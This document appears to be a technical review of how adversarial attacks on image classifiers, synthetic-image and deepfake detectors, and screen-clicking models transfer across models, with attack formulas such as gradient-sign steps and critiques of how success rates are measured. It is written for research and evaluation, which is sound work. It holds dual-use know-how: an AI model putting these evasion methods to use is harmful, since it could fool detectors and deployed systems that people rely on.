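# How well adversarial attacks work under conditions they were not trained for, and how this is measured

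## What changes between building an attack and using it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for pictures that look unchanged to a person but that an image classifier mislabels. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), adding a faint pattern that looks like noise to a photograph of a panda made GoogLeNet, a strong image model of its day, label it "gibbon". The pattern shifted each pixel value by 0.007 on the model's input scale, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can store. Reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint the example.

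Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image altered to mislead one network often misleads another. This property, called transfer, lets people attack models they cannot inspect. An attacker builds the altered image on one model and uses it on another, perhaps after resizing or photographing it. How well the attack still works depends on which of these things changed, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what changed.

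### Budget, access and aim

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, and the perturbation budget is the largest perturbation a test allows. For images, the budget is usually a limit per pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used 8/255 in a benchmark of more than 30 attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allowed twice as much, 16/255, in its benchmark, so the two sets of success rates are not directly comparable. Some tests instead limit the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation, which permits large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

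Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model under attack. White-box access means full access, including to the model's parameters and its gradients (how the output would respond to a small change in each input value). Black-box access means anything less. Some black-box attackers send the model queries and adjust the input according to the scores or labels that come back, while transfer attackers send no queries. In the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has complete access to a surrogate model and builds the adversarial examples there without querying the victim model. Many papers call the surrogate the "source" or "substitute" and the victim the "target", a use of the word that is unrelated to "targeted" attacks.

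An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce an answer chosen in advance. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, an untargeted attack can succeed by making a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found such mistakes uninteresting and added an attack aimed at the category the model rated least likely. Targeted attacks tend to carry over to other models much less well. *MissClick* (2026) measured both kinds on UGround and OS-Atlas, two models that take a screenshot and return the place to click. With no further optimisation on the new model, the untargeted attack carried over from UGround to OS-Atlas in 38.56% of cases and in the opposite direction in 17.01%. The targeted attack carried over in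 8.71% and 3.37% of cases, respectively.

### One gradient-sign step, and many

Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the surrogate, $\epsilon$ for the budget and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The basic attack looks for

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y).$$

The condition under the "max" is the per-pixel budget. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, while the attack keeps them fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

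For a deep network there is no practical way to solve this exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues approximated it by treating the loss as linear in the neighbourhood of $x$. The gradient then gives, for every pixel, the direction in which the loss rises, and the best use of a per-pixel budget is to spend all of it on every pixel at once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

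The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute. They explain why so small a change can matter with a single linear unit that has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the unit's output by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less, because its contributions mostly cancel.

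Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step with a smaller size $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Clipping returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the nearest allowed value. One version of the attack moves each pixel by 1 out of 255 per step and takes 20 steps for a budget of 16. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired label and subtracts the step, so that the loss for that label falls. Because the iterated attack recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow the curvature of the surrogate's loss, while the single-step attack relies on a linear approximation made at the starting point. This makes the iterated attack more effective on the surrogate, but not always on other models.

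### Three ways of building an attack

A per-image attack runs a new optimisation like this one for every input, so the attacker needs the surrogate each time, and each result works for one picture.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked instead for a single perturbation that changes the model's label for most natural images. Their algorithm builds the perturbation by going through a set of images. If the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would move the perturbed image across a decision boundary and adds it to the perturbation. Whenever the perturbation exceeds the size limit, the algorithm shrinks it back to that limit. Once the perturbation is built, attacking a new image only requires adding it to that image.

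A perturbation generator is a neural network trained once to turn any input into an adversarial one in a single pass. The network in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) takes an image and outputs a perturbation fitted to it and scaled to the budget. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate and can produce perturbations in milliseconds.

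Universal perturbations and generators save time because they are built before the new picture arrives, but they have to generalise to new inputs as well as to new models. A per-image attack only has to transfer from surrogate to victim, since it is optimised on the picture it alters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both kinds of generalisation. They built a perturbation for the classifier ResNet-152 from 10,000 images, with a limit of 10 out of 255 per pixel. It changed the label of 85.4% of those images and 84.0% of new images from the same collection, but its success rate fell to between 45.5% and 50.5% on five other networks. The small loss on new images depended on having enough images to build from. With only 500, a perturbation for GoogLeNet fooled a little over 30% of unseen images, against roughly 80% with 10,000.

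*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into its test protocol. The paper tests attacks on detectors that separate synthetic pictures from photographs, and it treats a change of image generator (the model that made the picture) as a shift only for its trained attack. Some pictures can still be harder for per-image attacks than others. One of these attacks, MIG, had full access to the detector GramNet, but GramNet still caught 17.6% of the pictures from the image generator VAR, compared with an average of 1.56% across all pairings of detector and generator. MIG did not have to generalise to VAR, so the higher rate means those pictures were harder to disguise from GramNet.

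### The conditions that can shift

A test has five conditions: the model, its training data and labels, the distribution of inputs, any processing of the inputs before they reach the model, and the task.

Most transfer tests vary the model. A model here means an architecture together with its parameters, so two networks with the same architecture count as different models if their training started from different random weights.

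Training data and labels often stay the same between building an attack and using it, so they are easy to overlook. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, reviewed published transfer attacks and found that in most evaluations the surrogate and the victim had learned from overlapping data and sorted pictures into the same categories. They object to calling this black-box, since a real attacker may know neither the data nor the categories. The benchmark by Li and colleagues explicitly assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training data and nothing else. Both approaches are workable, but they give different results. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), which studies detectors of synthetic pictures, keeps the detection method fixed and changes only the training data. The attacker knows how the victim works but builds the attack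 on a detector trained with pictures from another image generator, and the attack transfers in almost every case.

The input distribution shifts when the images being attacked differ in kind from those used to build the attack. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained perturbation generators on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and used them to attack ImageNet photographs. In their hardest setting, the surrogate was a model for reading X-rays, so the model, its training data and its labels changed along with the images.

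Processing covers everything that happens to the input before it reaches the classifier. Li and colleagues tested a mild form by restoring the resizing and cropping that deployed classifiers normally apply, and the victim models' average accuracy under an iterated attack rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Printing and photographing an image is rougher. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone, and found that the classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong, though nothing in the attack had allowed for a camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with a newer phone and reported that printing destroyed the perturbations from ordinary one-step and iterated attacks, and that only attacks that took the distortion into account succeeded. Because these results conflict,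 whether an attack survives printing must depend on more than the attack itself.

The task is the kind of output the model must produce, such as one label per picture, one label per pixel, a label of real or synthetic, or a position on a screen. An attack built on a classifier and used against a model that labels every pixel moves to a different task, which also changes what counts as a wrong answer.

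An experiment that changes several conditions at once cannot show which one affected the attack's success. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) criticize an earlier comparison of four deepfake detection pipelines for this, because it varied architecture, face extraction, preprocessing and data augmentation together. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, and tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. This design makes it possible to compare pairs that differ in only one respect.

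### Matched test, shifted test, transfer gap

A matched test uses the attack under the same conditions it was built under. A shifted test changes at least one of those conditions. The transfer gap is success in the matched test minus success in the shifted test, with success measured the same way in both.

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker uses a surrogate model to build an attack on an image classifier, then tests it on three models with the same 1,000 pictures.

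| Test | Victim's architecture | Victim's training data | Attack succeeds on | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | same | same | 950 (95%) | none |
| One shift | different | same | 600 (60%) | 35 points |
| Two shifts | different | different | 200 (20%) | 75 points |

The table does not show how large a drop a change of training data would cause by itself, because it includes no test with the same architecture and different data. The drops of 35 and 40 points are therefore not necessarily the separate effects of architecture and training data.

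In a real experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits into halves and trained three small networks: a narrow one and a wide one on the first half, and another narrow one on the second half. They scaled the perturbations up to a common strength. Examples built on the wide network misled that network every time, the narrow network with the same training data 96% of the time, and the narrow network with the other half of the data only 22% of the time. These results look much like the invented table. But examples built on the second-half narrow network misled the first-half narrow network 27% of the time and the wide network 50% of the time, so changing both data and architecture reduced the success rate less here than changing data alone. Perturbation strength also mattered. Before the scaling, the wide network's examples misled the other two networks only about 6% and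 5% of the time.

Readers also need the matched score to interpret a transfer gap, because an attack that rarely works anywhere has a small gap. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the iterated gradient-sign attack succeeded on 99.6% of images in the matched test. It succeeded on 36.5% against VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and on 7.5% against ViT, a transformer and so from a different family of architectures. The single-step version succeeded less often in the matched test, at 49.2%, but more often against both victims, at 54.6% on VGG-16 and 11.9% on ViT. Its gap on VGG-16 is therefore negative, at minus 5.4 points.

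### A neighbouring question

Research on robustness under distribution shift uses similar terms but measures how well a defence generalises, rather than an attack. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained defended classifiers on several kinds of picture and then tested them on a kind they had never seen. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one classifier's accuracy under attack was 76.0% on the familiar kinds and 56.7% on the unfamiliar one. Accuracy on clean pictures also dropped, from 92.8% to 75.3%, so part of the fall was not caused by the attack. The attacker in these tests has full access to the model and computes a new perturbation for every picture, familiar or not, whereas in a transfer test the attack is finished before the conditions change.

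## How success is counted

The size of a transfer gap depends on what counts as a success and which images the success rate covers. Papers use several definitions, sometimes under the same name. *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out four measures because most earlier work on perturbation generators had reported only one.

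### Four measures and a worked case

Write $v(x)$ for the victim model's label for an original image $x$, $v(x+\delta)$ for its label once the attack has added the perturbation $\delta$, and $y$ for the correct label. Let $D$ be the set of all test images, $C$ the images the victim first labels correctly, and $I$ the images it first gets wrong. Then

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{|\{x \in D : v(x+\delta) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

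$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in C : v(x+\delta) \ne y\}|}{|C|}$$

$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D : v(x+\delta) \ne v(x)\}|}{|D|}$$

$$\text{accidental correction rate} = \frac{|\{x \in I : v(x+\delta) = y\}|}{|I|}$$

The attack success rate covers only images the victim model labeled correctly before the attack. The fooling rate covers all images and counts any change of label as a success. Jeong and colleagues introduced the accidental correction rate, the share of the victim's existing errors that the attack corrects. In one of their examples, a model mislabeled a pelagic cormorant as an albatross, and the perturbation changed the label to the correct one.

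Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack.

| Before the attack | After the attack | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 |
| Right | Wrong | 240 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 100 |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 80 |

These counts give the four measures. They also give a fifth that some papers use, the plain error, which is the share of all attacked images that the victim model misclassifies.

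| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | (560 + 20) / 1,000 | 58% |
| Attack success rate | 240 / 800 | 30% |
| Fooling rate | (240 + 20 + 100) / 1,000 | 36% |
| Accidental correction rate | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Plain error | (240 + 100 + 80) / 1,000 | 42% |

Treating plain error as a success rate credits the attack with 180 mistakes on images the victim already got wrong. An attack that did nothing would score 20% on plain error and zero on both the success rate and the fooling rate. The fooling rate has a different flaw because it counts the 20 images on which the attack corrected the victim's prediction.

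If $a$ is the victim's accuracy on clean images, $s$ the attack success rate and $r$ the accidental correction rate, then

$$\text{plain error} = a\,s + (1-a)(1-r).$$

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. The first term is the error the attack caused, and the second is the error that remains from before the attack. If a paper reports the clean accuracy, readers can therefore convert one measure into another, at least roughly.

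Relations like this one also help catch misprints. Jeong and colleagues tested a perturbation generator called LTP on classifiers of bird species, which had an average clean accuracy of 86.91%. They report a success rate of 45.32%, a fooling rate of 8.75% and an accidental correction rate of 49.31%. The fooling rate cannot be 8.75%, because the attack overturned correct labels on about 39% of all images. The paper appears to have swapped the last two figures. With them switched back, the formula gives an adversarial accuracy within a tenth of a percentage point of the published 48.74%.

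### Two meanings of "fooling rate"

Nakka and Alahi (2025), like Jeong and colleagues, define the "fooling rate" in *NAT* as the share of images whose label changes. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, instead define it as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of adversarial images that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the victim.

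Suppose that in the worked case the surrogate misclassified 600 of the attacked images, and the victim misclassified 300 of those. The fooling rate is then 50% by Yu and colleagues' definition and 36% by Jeong and colleagues' definition. The first figure excludes the other 120 images that the victim got wrong, because they did not fool the surrogate. This kind of ratio measures how much of an attack's success carries over to the victim, but does not penalise failure on the surrogate. An attack that fooled the surrogate on ten images and the victim on nine of them would score 90%.

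The distinction matters little when an attack fools its surrogate on almost every image, as most of the attacks Yu and colleagues tested do. One exception, IR, fooled its surrogate ResNet-50 on 4,642 of 5,000 images (92.84%). Its reported success rates on other convolutional networks and on transformers are all multiples of 0.02 percentage points. Dividing by 5,000 produces such multiples and dividing by 4,642 generally does not, so the tables may use all 5,000 images as the denominator despite the stated definition.

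### Combining results from several models

Benchmarks test each attack on many victims, and some also build it on many surrogates. Li and colleagues built attacks on ten networks in turn and tested each on the other nine. For each surrogate, they average the adversarial accuracy over the victims, then report the average, lowest and highest of these ten figures. They call the lowest "best" because it favors the attacker. Their strongest combination of standard techniques left the victims with an average accuracy of 42.42%. The figure was 32.74% with the transformer ViT-B as surrogate and 58.62% with the convolutional network Inception v3.

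The relevant figure depends on what the attacker knows. The average over the ten surrogates applies to an attacker who picks one at random, and the best case applies to one who picks the best surrogate. Li and colleagues identified the best surrogate from the victims' answers, so the best case is an optimistic estimate for an attacker who cannot see those answers.

Averaging over victim models also hides differences between them. One attack that Li and colleagues built on ResNet-50 left VGG-19 with an accuracy of 2.72% and ViT-B with 48.32%. The average accuracy over nine victims was 31.97%, but more networks like VGG-19 would have lowered it and more transformers would have raised it.

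Yu and colleagues tested attacks on 18 networks of four types and proposed three other ways of combining the results:

- Protocol 1 merges the 18 networks into one ensemble by averaging their outputs. The attack succeeds if the ensemble gives a wrong answer.
- Protocol 2 counts how many of the 18 networks an adversarial image fools, then averages that count over the images.
- Protocol 3 treats an image as a success only if it fools all 18.

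The three measures can give very different results for the same attack. When Yu and colleagues used ViT-B as the surrogate, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step fooled the ensemble on 36.62% of images. It fooled an average of 9.40 of the 18 networks, and fooled all 18 on 5.56% of images.

The two measures can also rank attacks differently. With Inception v3 as surrogate, an attack on the network's intermediate layers fooled 5.52 networks on average and the resizing attack 3.73, but the resizing attack fooled the ensemble slightly more often (2.20% against 1.98%). This is possible because the ensemble's answer depends on each member's confidence. A few confident networks with the right answer can outweigh several less confident ones with the wrong answer, whereas Protocol 2 counts each network equally.

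Two details make these scores harder to reuse. Yu and colleagues describe the averaged outputs in one place as probabilities and in another as logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. An ensemble's prediction can change depending on which it averages. The 18 networks also include the surrogate, the network used to build the attack. An ordinary iterated attack built on ResNet-50 fooled 4.22 networks on average, but one of these was always ResNet-50 itself, so only about 3.2 were other models.

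The average in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues has the same problem, because one of its 13 models is the surrogate, ResNet-50. The iterated gradient-sign attack, which almost never fails on the surrogate, averages 27.7% with the surrogate included and about 21.7% without it. Almost every attack in the benchmark's table of gradient-based methods scores above 95% on the surrogate, so the surrogate's score contributes a similar amount to most of the averages being compared. It contributes less to the single-step attack's average, because that attack fools the surrogate only about half the time.

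| Attack | Average of all 13 models | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient-sign step | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| Iterated gradient-sign attack | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| VA-I-FGSM, a variant of the iterated attack | 32.3% | 26.7% |

VA-I-FGSM does better than a single-step attack on the published average, which includes the surrogate, but worse on the average over only the other models, which measures transfer.

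### Errors the victim made before the attack

Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of all attacked images that the victim misclassifies. This is the plain error rate, so it includes images the victim would have misclassified without the attack. That makes little difference for most of their victims. For example, ViT's error under the iterated attack was only 7.5%, so its clean error could hardly have been higher unless the attack corrected many mistakes.

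How success is counted probably matters a great deal for one of the five defences in the benchmark, an adversarially trained model, which was attacked throughout its training and taught to label the attacked images correctly. Across the gradient-based attacks, the average success rate over all models ranges from 27.7% to 77.5%, but the rate for this model ranges only from 39.7% to 49.7%. An attack that hardly transfers to the other models still appears to succeed on this one about 40% of the time.

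The most likely explanation is that the model already got nearly 40% of the images wrong without any attack. Results for targeted attacks support this explanation. An ordinary mistake rarely matches the label the attacker chose, and most targeted attacks in the benchmark score between 0% and 0.3% on this model. One of them scored 80.5% on the undefended VGG-16 but 0.2% on this model. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model that resists attacks should resist targeted ones most.

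Wang and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy on the unaltered images, which would settle the matter. They cite *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) as the source of the defence. Wong and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier that kept 43% accuracy when an attacker with full access to the model changed each pixel by up to 2/255. Such an attack cannot raise accuracy, so the classifier's error on unaltered images is at most 57%. An error near 40% is consistent with that limit, but the limit is too loose to confirm it.

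If the clean error were 39% and the attacks corrected none of the model's existing mistakes, the published range would correspond to success rates of about 1% to 18%. The model in that column would then resist most of these attacks almost completely.

Jeong and colleagues report clean accuracy for three adversarially trained victim models. The figures below are for the perturbation generator they used as a baseline.

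| Adversarially trained victim | Clean error | Plain error after the attack | Attack success rate | Accidental correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 23.67% | 31.46% | 14.95% | 15.30% |
| ViT | 51.18% | 54.36% | 11.72% | 4.96% |
| ConvNeXt | 41.56% | 46.12% | 10.26% | 3.46% |

Inception v3 had the lowest error rate of the three models, but the attack's success rate was highest against it. The attack overturned 14.95% of its correct answers and corrected 15.30% of its errors. Accuracy still fell by about 8 points because the model started with far more correct answers than errors.

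RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, avoids the problem because its evaluation code returns both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Transfer benchmarks could do the same by adding one row to each table for the victim models' error on the original images.

### Several attempts per image

A success rate usually assumes one adversarial image per original. If the attacker makes several and only one has to work, the rate can only rise. With $k$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. For example, if $p = 0.25$, ten attempts give about a 94% chance of at least one success.

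Real attempts are not independent, because on some images every version of an attack fails. Nakka and Alahi trained 40 perturbation generators, each aimed at a different neuron of the surrogate VGG-16, and counted the attack on an image as successful if any of the first $k$ generators changed the image's label.

| Victims | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
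| 7 transformers | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |

With ten attempts, the success rate on the transformers reached 44.9%, less than half of what it would be if the attempts were independent. The later generators were probably weaker on their own, because Nakka and Alahi ordered them by how well they transferred to another network, and this may explain part of the shortfall.

The older generators used as baselines had one attempt each, and the best of them reached 71.5% on the convolutional networks, so the fair comparison is with 84.0%, not 96.2%. Extra attempts also change the threat model, because the attacker must see the victim model's outputs to know which image worked, and a pure transfer attacker cannot see them. The measure here is the fooling rate, so an image counts as a success even if the only label change in 40 attempts was from a wrong label to the right one.

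The same issue arises when attacks with full access to a model use random restarts, in which the attacker repeats the optimisation from different starting points and keeps the most damaging result. Wong and colleagues measured adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, using 50 steps and ten restarts. They also quote a rival defence's accuracy of 45.80%, noting that it was measured under a weaker attack with 20 steps and no restarts. Under the stronger attack, that figure could only stay the same or fall. Prompt attacks on language models depend even more on repeated attempts, and someone must also judge whether a reply counts as a success.

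### Which images, and how many

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 images. Li and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Nakka and Alahi each used 5,000. Jeong and colleagues used all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, objecting that earlier sample sizes were often arbitrary. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a rate of 50%, that is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images, 1.4 for 5,000 and 0.4 for 50,000. Rates calculated from fewer images are less certain. For example, the accidental correction rate of 10% in the worked case is calculated from 200 images, so its margin is about 4 points.

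Two attacks tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than their totals allow if the paper reports the result for each image. Suppose one attack succeeds on 320 of 1,000 images and another on 300. If the first succeeds on every image that the second does and on 20 more, it is very probably stronger. If each attack succeeds on many images where the other fails, say 160 for the first and 140 for the second, the difference of 20 could easily be chance.

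Very strict criteria need especially large samples. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, most of the scores Yu and colleagues report under Protocol 3 are between 0.04% and 0.12%, or two to six images out of 5,000.

These margins account only for the random sampling of images, not for the choice of victims or the way researchers select images before the test. Li and colleagues kept only images that every victim labelled correctly. In the worked case, with a single victim, this would mean dropping the 200 initial errors. The accidental correction rate would then be undefined, because no initial errors would remain. The success rate, the fooling rate and the plain error would all be 30%, which is an advantage because the choice between them would no longer matter.

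Selecting images this way probably makes them easier than average to classify. A picture that ten different networks all label correctly is likely to be clear, and so may be harder to disguise than a typical picture. Each new victim may also mislabel some of the selected images without any attack, so a strict test would have to select the images again and rerun the earlier results. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting accuracy instead of success rate. Yu and colleagues kept images that their seven surrogates labelled correctly, but did not require the same of the other eleven victims, so those victims may have mislabelled some images even before the attack.

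## Why an attack carries over to another model, or fails to

Researchers have explained transfer by the geometry of the two models' losses, by patterns in the training data, by overfitting during the attack, and by how a classifier responds to the perturbation itself. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same attack. They lead to different predictions about which changes in conditions an attack should survive, and each fits some results poorly.

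### Aligned gradients

Write $\hat\ell$ for the surrogate's loss, $\ell$ for the victim's, and $\hat\delta$ for the perturbation the attacker computes on the surrogate. If the victim's loss is roughly linear near the original input $x$, then

$$\ell(x+\hat\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \hat\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x).$$

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from this approximation. Under a limit $\epsilon$ on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the surrogate's loss rises most along its own gradient, so the attacker picks $\hat\delta = \epsilon \nabla\hat\ell / \|\nabla\hat\ell\|$. Substituting this gives the rise in the victim's loss:

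$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \, \|\nabla \ell\| \cos\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, and its cosine measures their alignment. The size of the victim's gradient, $\|\nabla\ell\|$, measures its sensitivity to small changes. An attacker with full access to the victim gets a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the full-access rise in loss that an attack transferred from another model achieves.

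When the budget limits how much each pixel can change, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. Changing a pixel raises the victim's loss if the surrogate's and victim's gradients have the same sign there, and lowers it otherwise. If the signs agree on pixels that carry 60% of the victim's total absolute gradient, the attack raises the loss by 60 − 40 = 20% as much as an attack with full access to the victim would.

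An attack direction can work even if its cosine with the victim's gradient is low. If changing the victim's answer takes only a fraction $\alpha$ of the rise in loss that full access would allow, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least $\alpha$ will work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove that up to $1/\alpha^2$ such directions can be at right angles to one another, which gives 44 for $\alpha = 0.15$. On a small, fully connected network for handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 such directions per image, about 25 of which also fooled a second network. Between two convolutional networks, the figures were 15 and 2.

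They also measured how far an image has to move before its label changes. In the surrogate's adversarial direction, this took 1.64 units on average. The surrogate's boundary was only 0.32 units from that of an undefended victim and 0.63 from that of an adversarially trained one. The attack's budget was 5 units, so it went well past both boundaries. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate should transfer much worse, as the unscaled perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues did.

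The formula leaves out the smoothness of the surrogate, which matters once the attacker takes many steps. Demontis and colleagues measure it by retraining the surrogate on different samples of data and recording how much its loss at the attack point varies. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may have found a local maximum that exists only in one trained copy of the surrogate.

Their main test used handwritten 8s and 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for surrogates and victims. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each kind of model, mostly by changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. The simpler models had smaller gradients and were harder to attack. They were also better surrogates on average, even with a fifth of the training data. When the alignment between two models was higher, the transferred attack tended to cause a larger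 share of the error that a full-access attack caused in the victim. A second test, on Android malware, gave largely the same results.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also finds that attacks transfer better from smooth surrogates, in this case with deeper networks on CIFAR-10. When the victim was trained with altered data, a surrogate trained the same way was not the best choice. The best surrogates were trained with a method that seeks flat regions of parameter space, combined with a penalty on the network's response to changes in its input.

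Alignment alone cannot explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, because $\cos\theta$ is the same in both. In *MissClick*, for example, the attack carried over from UGround to OS-Atlas more than twice as often as from OS-Atlas to UGround. Differences in sensitivity or smoothness might explain such gaps, but sensitivity is hard to compare across kinds of model. In the digit test, weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

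For a very small perturbation the formula follows from calculus, so no experiment could refute it. Applying it to perturbations of realistic size assumes that gradients at the original input still predict their effect, and that assumption could fail. It clearly fails for random forests. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no effect. Attacks from most other models nevertheless fooled the forests on digits. One tree split on whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests held up much better on malware, probably because the attacker could add at most 30 features and so rarely affected enough of the trees.

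Alignment also requires both models to take their input in the same coordinates, as image classifiers do with pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that perturbations of pixels transferred between classifiers, while perturbations of internal representations hardly did. It also proves, under its assumptions, that strong transfer of representation perturbations becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of dimensions in the representation grows.

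### Shared features that people do not perceive

One explanation for why separately trained networks have aligned gradients is that the useful directions are in the data. Tramèr and colleagues built a perturbation without a surrogate model. They took the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average 7, and used it to shift each digit towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network, although people could still read the digits.

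Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make a more general claim. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

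$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Training teaches a network to use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Two networks trained on similar data therefore tend to learn the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features for one network will reverse them for the other.

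To test whether such features exist, they made a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose a new label, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary trained classifier calls it a cat.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

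One version used random new labels. The other used a fixed replacement for each class, so all dogs might be relabeled as cats. The fixed version is the harder test, because a classifier that learned what dogs look like would label real dogs as cats.

| Training set of the new classifier | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
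| Perturbed images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that helps to classify real images.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-label dataset built with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is the most direct evidence linking the features to transfer, though it comes from five architectures.

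If the explanation is right, changing a model's architecture should reduce transfer less than changing which features of the training data predict the label. Tramèr and colleagues built an extreme case of the second change. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they altered two central pixels in each image so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can predict the label perfectly from this cue, but a linear model cannot use it. Both models could still be attacked, but attacks made for one did not work on the other.

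The digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues fits the non-robust features explanation less well. Even the scaled-up perturbations transferred less than half the time between the two narrow networks, which were trained on different halves of the data. Both halves should contain the same non-robust features, so either the networks learned different ones or much of each perturbation exploited patterns that appeared by chance in one half.

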